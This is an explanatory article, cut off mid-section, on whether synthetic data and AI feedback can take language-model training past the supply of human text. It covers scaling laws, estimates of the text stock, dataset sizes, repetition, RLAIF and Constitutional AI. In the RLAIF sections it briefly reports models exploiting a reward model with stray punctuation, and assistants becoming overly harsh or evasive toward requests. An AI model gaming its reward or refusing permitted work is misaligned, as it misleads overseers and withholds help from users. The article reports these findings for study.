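# Can AI feedback and synthetic data take well-resourced labs beyond the limits of human-generated data?

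## What is the argument?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. They learn mostly from material that people wrote, such as web pages, books, news and computer code. For years the most reliable way to get a better model was to train a bigger one on more of this material, but the supply is finite. Since about 2023, AI companies and their critics have argued over whether models can make their own training data instead, by writing text, grading answers and practising on tasks that a computer can mark. If they can, companies can make up for a shortage of human-written text by using more computing power, which the richest companies can buy.

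### How a model learns

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, software splits a very large body of text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

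Post-training is all the training after that. Some of it teaches the model to imitate example answers. Most of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People repeatedly choose the better of two answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the scores.

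Pretraining uses far more human data than RLHF. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human preference labels. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens of text. Removing the need for preference labels therefore does almost nothing about the shortage of text.

### The scaling law

The standard measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A loss of 1.97 is equivalent, on average, to splitting the probability evenly among about seven tokens.

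A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At the AI company DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
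- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Human text is not fully predictable, so E is above zero.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size.
- B/D^β is the penalty for a limited amount of training text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

The accompanying rule for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations in the adjustment afterwards.

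Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to split a fixed compute budget C between parameters N and training tokens D. They found that the two should grow in proportion, so a model with twice the parameters should get twice the tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This result gave labs a strong reason to want more text.

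The published constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The corrected formula makes it easy to see what happens when the text runs out:

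| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND), FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.909 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 |

If the amount of training text, D, is fixed, increasing the model size, N, shrinks only the A/N^α term. The B/D^β term doesn't change, so the loss can approach E + B/D^β but not fall below it. A hundredfold increase in compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more text, gives a lower loss than training an infinitely large model on the original text.

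The third decimal place means little here, since the standard error on B is more than half of B. The formula also predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated to larger training runs, as *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports. Labs also often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which uses up text even faster. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers exceed it because smaller models are cheaper to run.

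The formula assumes that the model sees each token about once. A lab short of text can train on the same text repeatedly. Earlier research reviewed in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that this works nearly as well as fresh text for up to about four passes, after which the gains shrink quickly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University tested an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual recipe, too many passes or too many parameters made the loss rise again, because the models were memorising the sample. Much stronger regularisation, which keeps parameter values small, prevented this, and the loss then fell steadily towards a floor of 3.43 as models grew. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the floor further, and the best combination of these methods did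 as well as the usual recipe would with about five times the text. Better training methods can therefore make up for some missing data, perhaps a good deal of it, but in these experiments the loss still had a floor.

### The premises

The forecast that labs will get past this limit with data from models comes down to five claims.

1. Public human text will not grow as fast as labs want to train.
2. Models can write and grade training data.
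3. A model trained on such data can surpass the model that made it.
4. The price of this data is mainly compute, so labs with the most compute gain most.
5. More scale still brings new capabilities.

The conclusion that AI can go far beyond human data depends on premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. Premise 4 matters only for the further claim that well-resourced labs will be the ones to do it. If only premise 4 were false, many labs would get past the limit together. If premise 3 were false but premise 4 were true, the richest labs would get the largest share of a modest gain.

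Premise 1 is that the supply of human-generated text limits training. Kim and colleagues, citing estimates from 2024, say that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If parameters and tokens grow in step, four times the compute requires twice the tokens, so demand for text would double each year. How soon labs would run short also depends on the size of the existing stock, which is estimated separately. If premise 1 were false, models might still learn from their own output, but labs would have much less need for them to do so.

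Premise 2 is the easiest to accept, at least in its weak form. Labs have used models to write and grade training data for years. Much of this is distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher" model. Distillation spreads existing abilities, and it can continue indefinitely without any model exceeding the best teacher.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has set out the usual objection that generated data comes from the same distribution as today's best models, so it may not help produce better ones. He did not find this decisive, and guessed that text from OpenAI's GPT-4 was varied enough to help train GPT-5.

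A stronger reply is that judging an answer can be easier than producing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave this argument to a "Believer" in *Will scaling work?* (2023), an essay written as a debate. Suppose a model completes a hard proof once in a hundred attempts. If something can pick out the successful attempt, training on it may raise the rate to ten in a hundred, then ninety, and then the model can start on harder proofs. The selection adds information that the average attempt lacked. The method therefore depends on how good the selector is, and the essay's "Sceptic" doubted that it had achieved much so far, arguing that reinforcement learning brought out abilities a model already had and that no one had shown it adding new ones.

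Supporters' favorite precedent is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first imitated expert human games, then played millions of games against itself and became stronger than any human player. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) that finding the equivalent of the self-play step for language models was a key research problem. The comparison is only partly fair, because there is no rule for deciding which of two essays is better, as there is for deciding who won a game of Go.

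The obvious basis for premise 4 is price. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a human preference label cost about $1 or more in 2026, and a label from a leading model cost less than a cent. But as Lambert concludes from these figures, cheap labels help everyone who could not afford human ones. The premise favours rich labs only if the useful data takes a great deal of compute to produce, and low prices per label do not show that it does.

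Premise 5 links loss to usefulness. The scaling law predicts how well a model guesses human text, but not what the model can do. Some forecasters expect emergent capabilities, which are abilities that the trend among smaller models did not predict. The argument requires only that further training keeps producing models that can do things their predecessors could not, even if those abilities were predictable.

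### Three different substitutions

The argument involves replacing people in three different parts of training. Its proponents often speak of "AI feedback" or "synthetic data" as if either phrase covered all three.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in the narrow sense, a model replaces human raters in choosing the better answer. Bai and colleagues, who coined the term, had a model compare pairs of answers against a short list of written principles, then trained the reward model on its choices. They used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmlessness. This is good evidence that a model can replace human raters on a question they can already judge competently. The assistant still got its knowledge of the world from pretraining on human text.

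**Replacing human text with synthetic text.** A model can write or rewrite documents for pretraining, which directly addresses the term B/D^β. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes this as using compute to make up for a scarcity of fresh tokens. Some results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about premise 3. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reviews three recent attempts to fit scaling laws to synthetic pretraining data. In all three, the generator was stronger than the models that learned from it, so any gains may simply come from distillation. One of the three studies also found that rephrased text worked best as roughly 30% of a mixture and did worse than natural text when used alone.

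**Replacing human examples with machine-checked tasks.** The model attempts a problem and a program scores the result, such as by running code against its tests or passing a proof to a proof checker. The score is a checkable reward that doesn't depend on any model's judgment. This makes the method the most similar to AlphaGo's self-play and the most natural candidate for premise 3. However, a great deal of valuable work has no such test. The scaling law above also doesn't cover this method, because it describes how well a model predicts human text, not how well it solves problems such as proofs.

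Success in one of these does not carry over to the others. A model that agrees with crowdworkers about which answer is less harmful may still write poor training documents, and a model's improvement at programming by running tests is not evidence that it can grade an essay. People have used terms that blur these differences from early on. In *Beyond human data* (2023), Lambert complained that people were confusing RLAIF with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's particular method, and proposed "reinforcement learning from computational feedback" as a wider term that would cover both AI judges and unit tests. Grouping them makes sense for an engineer, who can use either with the same training software. It is less helpful for forecasting, because an AI judge, unlike a unit test, may share the blind spots of the model it scores.

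### How the argument arose

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to supervise AI systems that might one day outperform their supervisors, to make the rules behind a model's behaviour readable, and to avoid collecting new labels each time those rules changed. They were not concerned about running out of text. They attached the condition that the supervisor's abilities must keep pace with those of the supervised model. Later enthusiasts tended to leave this condition out.

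The data shortage became part of the discussion in 2023. Patel's Sceptic claimed that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more data than was available. The Believer proposed synthetic data, and cited Constitutional AI as a sign that models judge better than they write. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Patel that data would probably "not be a blocker", but declined to give details. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would produce human-level AI by 2040, and thought the outlook bleak if synthetic data failed.

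By mid-2024 the problem was known as the "data wall". In June the research group Epoch AI forecast that developers would exhaust public text between 2026 and 2032 (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*). Aschenbrenner's essay, published the same month, became the best-known version of the optimistic case. He expected the labs to spend billions of dollars on synthetic data, self-play and RL and probably to succeed, though he allowed "a very real chance things stall out". He also predicted that some labs would pull away from others and that open-source developers would struggle, because labs had stopped publishing their methods. This secrecy is a different mechanism from premise 4, and it could favour a small lab with a good idea.

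The argument reached a wider public that winter. In November, remarks to Reuters by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a debate about whether deep learning was "hitting a wall", which *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* (2024), in the newsletter Obsolete, covered at the time. In December, Sutskever told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end because "we have but one internet". Tramel (2026), a synthetic data researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, opened a lecture with that line. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that AI training had already exhausted human knowledge and that synthetic data was the way forward. Fortune (2025) reported his description of a model that writes an essay and then grades it, which mixes synthetic text with AI ratings.

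Labs meanwhile put more of their effort into RL. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) judged, partly from rumour, that OpenAI was mostly focused on scaling up RL. By 2026 the continuing dispute over data had extended to forecasts that AI systems would soon automate AI research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasted those forecasts with the doubts of people who expect a data shortage to hold such systems back.

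## How soon does human-written text run out?

As far as anyone outside the labs can tell, public human text has not run out yet. The largest datasets that developers have credibly disclosed hold 30 to 36 trillion tokens, and the best-known estimate of the usable stock is about 300 trillion. The real gap is smaller, because that estimate counts the same text several times. Several leading labs keep their dataset sizes secret.

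### The 300 trillion estimate

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?* in 2022 and rewrote it in 2024 using a new method. In the 2024 version, they forecast that developers would exhaust public text between 2026 and 2032.

The researchers first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they could measure, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and worked back to a total of about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published median is 510 trillion, presumably because it comes from a simulation over the whole range of each input, and its 95%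 interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of that text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that labs could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They relied on filtering experiments by other teams, one of which got its best results by keeping only about a tenth of a Common Crawl sample.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) then scaled the figure back up, because a lab can train on good text more than once. Their summary of the new version puts the gain from repetition at two to five times. Using the geometric midpoints of the two ranges gives 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2, or a little over 320 trillion tokens. Their published figure is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens are distinct, good text, and the rest come from repetition.

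They averaged two projections of demand. One extended the historical trend, in which training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year and the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The other started from a forecast of training compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. They expected the supply of text to grow by at most 10% a year, so the year it is fully used depends almost entirely on demand. Their median estimate for that year was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

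In 2022 the same team wrongly predicted that labs would use up the stock of high-quality text by 2024, estimating it at only about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform books and scientific papers as training text, and that repeating text did little harm. The stock depends partly on what labs know how to use, so it may grow again as they learn to use more.

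### How much text a training run needs

At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so the compute rule C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 0.3D². A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 18 trillion tokens, and 300 trillion tokens are enough for about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. (Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10²⁸, which corresponds to a stock of 400 trillion.)

Since compute rises with the square of the data, doubling the supply of text allows four times the compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Each doubling of the text supply therefore delays the point at which text runs out by about one year. By this measure, several of the remedies below would help less than they seem to.

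Labs reach the limit sooner if they overtrain, which means using more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a model that is cheaper to run. If a lab multiplies this ratio by k, it needs √k times as many tokens for the same compute, and it uses up the stock with 1/k as much compute.

| Tokens per parameter | Tokens for 10²⁶ FLOP | Tokens for 10²⁷ FLOP | Compute that uses up 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
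| 20 | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100 (5× overtraining) | 41 trillion | 129 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 200 (10×) | 58 trillion | 183 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2,000 (100×) | 183 trillion | 577 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was overtrained by about 10×. Using a simple model of developers' revenues and costs, Villalobos and colleagues found that overtraining by up to 100× might be profitable. They calculated that labs would use up the stock of human-written text by 2027 with 5× overtraining and by 2025 with 100×.

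The 2025 date has passed without any sign of a lab training on that much text, possibly in part because heavy overtraining is too expensive for the largest models. Villalobos and colleagues note that developers mostly reserve it for smaller ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was overtrained by close to 100×, about ten times the ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Dataset sizes since the forecast

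Epoch AI's table of training datasets runs to August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives a later figure in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including images |
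| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 33 trillion |

(Epoch's table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with no stated basis. The entry for the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day is 23 trillion, so the larger figure is best ignored.)

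Between April 2024 and April 2025, the largest dataset in this list grew 2.4-fold, matching the historical rate. Another year at that rate would have produced a dataset of about 86 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek's was slightly smaller than Alibaba's from the year before. This is weak evidence of a slowdown at the frontier, since DeepSeek trains with less compute than the largest American labs and those labs disclose little. A slowdown would be consistent with Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which describes companies devoting large amounts of compute to reasoning by further training pretrained models. That kind of training needs far less human text than pretraining.

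DeepSeek-V4 was also heavily overtrained. Its two versions are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and the smaller Flash has 13 billion out of 284 billion. By the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters, training Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute would need fewer than 6 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion. Flash was trained on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter. The comparison is loose, because DeepMind derived the ratio of 20 from models that use all their parameters for every token, but it shows how a lab well behind the compute frontier can use a large share of the available text.

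DeepSeek describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, which is about a ninth of the 300 trillion estimate and about a third of the distinct, good text. The second comparison is fairer because the description suggests that DeepSeek went through the corpus about once.

Epoch AI has not changed its estimate of the stock of public human text much. In *AI in 2030*, it still puts the stock between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, and expects that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030. The report gives 2.7-fold annual growth for language datasets, while Epoch's own data page gives 3.7-fold, so even the past trend is uncertain. If datasets grew 2.7-fold a year from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, they would pass 100 trillion in mid-2027 and 300 trillion in mid-2028. Labs would have to start repeating most of their text in mid-2027, and by mid-2028 they would gain little from repeating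 it further.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even with only 300 trillion tokens, a lab could keep making its models larger and gain the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the improvement levelled off. The corrected Chinchilla formula also implies that most of the benefit of more text has already been gained. Its data penalty, B/D^β, falls from 0.075 at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to 0.023 at 36 trillion and 0.011 at 300 trillion. These figures extrapolate far beyond the small models used to fit the formula, and a small fall in loss may still make a large difference to what a model can do.

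### Getting more from the same text

Labs can stretch a corpus by having models rewrite it or by training on it repeatedly. The original scaling law cannot be used to estimate the benefit of repetition because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, D in that formula is the same whether the tokens are fresh or repeated.

Muennighoff and colleagues supplied the standard correction in 2023. They replaced D with an effective amount of data,

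D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

- U is the number of distinct tokens.
- R is the number of repeats after the first pass.
- R\* is a constant, about 15 in their experiments, that sets how fast repetition loses its value.

Four passes over a corpus are then equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes to about 10.5 times as much. Repetition can add at most 15 times the original corpus. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at five because getting close to the maximum takes a wasteful number of passes.

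Kim and colleagues, whose experiments with 200 million tokens came up earlier, found that the formula overestimates the benefit of many passes over the same data. Under the formula, another pass always helps a little, but in their experiments the loss eventually rose. Muennighoff's team had also seen this, and left most such runs out when fitting the formula. Kim and colleagues prevented the rise with weight decay, a form of regularisation. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and even then the best number of passes was only 8 to 16.

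The usual recipe reached a loss of 3.75 at best. Extrapolation suggests that loss could fall to 3.43 with a single regularised model of infinite size, and to 3.17 with infinitely many such models averaged together. The best combination the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual recipe would do with 3.75 times the text. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but the team also trained a single small model on the output of eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

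They also trained an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters further on mathematical text. Eight versions trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks. One version trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Some of the apparent saving in data, of more than 17 times, probably reflects a weak baseline, because the 73-billion-token run used an older recipe. Smaller batches and repetition alone raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%.

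It is still unclear whether any of this holds at the scale of a leading lab. The pretraining experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the saving stayed roughly constant over that range. A lab would need it to hold at around 100 trillion tokens, some 60,000 times more. If it did, making text go five times as far would let the lab use about 27 times the compute, which is a little over two years of compute growth at current rates.

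Later research has tried to describe repetition and other uses of extra compute with one formula. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* introduces an "effectiveness function" for each training strategy. The function discounts training beyond the amount that would be optimal with unlimited fresh text. With this discount, runs that exceed that amount fall on the same line as ordinary ones. A lab could use such a formula to decide when to stop repeating text and pay for something else.

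### Private text, images and video

The estimate covers text that search engines can index, including text that publishers refuse to let AI companies use. Owners of text have started to charge for it. Fortune (2024) reported on deals that gave labs access to Reddit posts and news articles, and DeepSeek (2026) lists both licensed proprietary datasets and public web data as sources for V4. Deals like these add little volume. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everything ever posted on Reddit comes to about 600 billion tokens, which is less than 2% of DeepSeek-V4's corpus. Labs presumably buy such text for its quality, freshness or legal safety.

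There is far more text that was never public. Elon Musk left it out when he claimed that AI had exhausted human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* objects to such claims, noting that developers built almost all of today's models with data from the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens. Adding both would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubted that labs would get even that much, because using private messages would be a grave breach of privacy, social media posts are poor training text, and the data is split among competing companies.

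Paying people to write is an impractical way to get text in bulk, though it may be useful for teaching particular skills. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Images, audio and video are more promising, but no one knows how to count them. Villalobos and colleagues treated an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. By that measure, the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Together that is about three times its raw text, which they thought was too little to prevent a bottleneck. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI suggested that such data might expand the public stock tenfold or more, which would delay the shortage by about three years.

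The bigger doubt is whether images and video can replace text at all. A model trained on a trillion tokens of video may learn a lot about how objects move but very little about contract law. The 2030 report's forecast depends on this, since labs will keep adding images and video only if such data improves valuable abilities as much as text does. The report also notes that models still did worse on simple questions about images than on harder questions in text.

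### Languages other than English

Text is spread unevenly across languages. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English and around 5% are in Chinese. If Chinese has the same share of the 510 trillion raw tokens, and a fifth of that is good enough to keep, there are about 5 trillion tokens of good Chinese text, less than a sixth of what DeepSeek used for V4. The true figure may be higher. Villalobos and colleagues warn that both Google's index and Common Crawl may under-represent the web outside the West, and one survey they cite puts the English share at only 20%.

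Labs have dealt with the scarcity of text in other languages mostly by training on English and relying on transfer between languages. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), about 8% of Llama 3's training mix was multilingual, or a little over a trillion tokens for all languages other than English combined. Research reviewed in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that good text in one language can partly substitute for scarce text in another.

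DeepSeek's test results suggest that English text is a poorer substitute for other languages when the knowledge is local. The base model of V4-Pro scored 90.1% on MMLU and 90.3% on a version translated into other languages, so general knowledge seems to carry over almost completely. It scored 51.1% on MultiLoKo, which asks about matters of local interest to speakers of each language. MMLU is multiple-choice and MultiLoKo isn't, so missing text doesn't explain the whole gap. But collecting more English text can't supply a fact that people have written down only in Thai. DeepSeek built a larger multilingual corpus for V4 to capture more of this knowledge. The smaller V4-Flash scored 42.2% on MultiLoKo, compared with 38.7% for the previous DeepSeek model, which has about three times as many active parameters.

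## How does reinforcement learning from AI feedback work?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, except that a model decides which answer is better. On tasks that ordinary people can judge, AI ratings have worked about as well as human ratings at a small fraction of the price. Some developers now have the model judge its own answers during training.

### From two answers to a reward

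Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it to imitate example answers. The model answers each prompt twice, with some randomness so that the answers differ.

A judge model then reads the prompt, both answers and a written principle, and chooses answer A or B. Bai and colleagues, for instance, asked which answer was less harmful. They recorded the probability the judge gave each answer, so that a narrow preference counted for less than a clear one.

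The order of the options can sway AI judges. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had judges of three sizes compare the same pairs of summaries in both orders. The smallest judge chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

The next step is to fit a reward model, r, which gives any single answer a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

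P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the judge should prefer each half the time. A lead of 1 implies that the judge prefers the better answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 implies 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the judge's labels as closely as possible.

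Finally, RL changes the original model to raise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

- π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers.
- π₀ is the model as it was before RL.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second. It is the average, over answers that the trained model writes, of log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)), and it is zero if nothing has changed.
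- β sets the price of moving away.

In words, the model should write answers that score well without becoming too different from the model it started as. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers like the starting model's, and its scores are less reliable for other kinds of answers. Lee and colleagues found that, even with the penalty, their trained models began adding stray full stops and spaces to the end of summaries, possibly because the reward model happened to score them higher.

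The formula has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β). If β is 0.5 and one answer scores 1 higher than another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows by a factor of about 7.4. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero probability. Real training runs stop well short of this solution, but it shows that this kind of RL mostly shifts probability among answers that the model could already produce. The next section discusses whether that limits what self-grading can achieve.

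### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first large demonstration, and it had a stage before RL in which the model corrected itself. Bai and colleagues began with a model they had trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it would readily assist with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had written the rest.

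In the paper's example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the idea. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time, and then trained a fresh base model to imitate the revised answers along with ordinary helpful ones.

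The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them did not noticeably change the scores. Using more principles did not raise the scores either, though Bai and colleagues expected it to make the answers more varied.

The model from this first stage then generated the pairs of answers for the RL stage. An AI judge labelled one pair for each of the 182,831 prompts, and the researchers combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so AI labels made up 57% of the reward model's data. People also wrote the principles and worked examples shown to the judge, and provided the ratings used to train the initial helpful model.

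Crowdworkers preferred this assistant to one trained on human labels, but the comparison was not quite even. The workers who supplied the older harmlessness labels had tended to reward evasive refusals, but those who compared the finished assistants were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained any objection. The assistant trained on human labels had therefore learned a standard that Anthropic no longer wanted, which probably explains part of its lower score. With AI feedback, Anthropic could have rewritten a principle and had the judge label everything again.

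With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh about harmful requests or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Bai and colleagues reduced these problems by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by using the judge's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels.

### Comparing AI labels with human labels

Bai and colleagues mixed human and AI labels, so they could not say how AI labels would do alone. Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared AI labels alone with human labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained the smallest version of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model family, once with existing human labels and once with labels from the largest version. Human evaluators then ranked the answers from both trained models and from the baseline, the same small model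 before RL.

RL made the answers longer, and people tend to prefer longer answers, so the researchers also estimated what each result would have been if the answers had been the same length. Those estimates are shown here in brackets.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
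| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| AI labels from a same-size judge preferred to baseline | 68% (59%) | not tested |
| Direct scoring preferred to baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |

More than half of the apparent gain on summaries came from length with both human and AI labels, and the two still tied after accounting for this. Combining them for summaries was no better than using human labels alone. AI labels did better on harmless dialogue, where evaluators rated 88% of the answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

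Using a judge the same size as the model being trained tests whether the method needs a stronger model to learn from. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time as a judge, compared with 78.0% for the largest. The model trained on its labels still beat the baseline almost as often as the one trained on the largest model's labels. A plausible reason is that the reward model averages over tens of thousands of labels, so many of the judge's errors cancel out.

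Direct scoring leaves out the reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during RL, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A reward model fitted to old answers becomes less accurate as the answers change. Direct scoring avoids this, but it requires running the judge on every attempt. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were exactly the same model, and evaluators still preferred the trained version to the starting model 66% of the time, a result Lee and colleagues called strict self-improvement.

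"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates that an AI label cost $0.06 at 2023 GPT-4 prices and a human label cost $0.67, about 11 times as much. At the 2026 prices in Lambert's textbook, a human label costs more than 100 times as much as an AI label. The most expensive human preference data can now cost more than $10 per prompt.

The experiment is a limited guide to current practice. Anyone can tell whether a summary of a Reddit post is good, and the model in training was small even for 2023. Lee and colleagues also reported that their best judge agreed with human annotators 78% of the time, compared with the 73–77% at which annotators agree with each other. But they measured the judge only on pairs where annotators were confident of their choice, which probably inflated its agreement rate.

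### Rubrics and judges that reason

Current judges often mark answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric includes checks that the answer names exactly five, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that each has a brief account of its historical significance. A judge can check criteria like these more reliably than it can rate the whole answer on a scale of 1 to 10.

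Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

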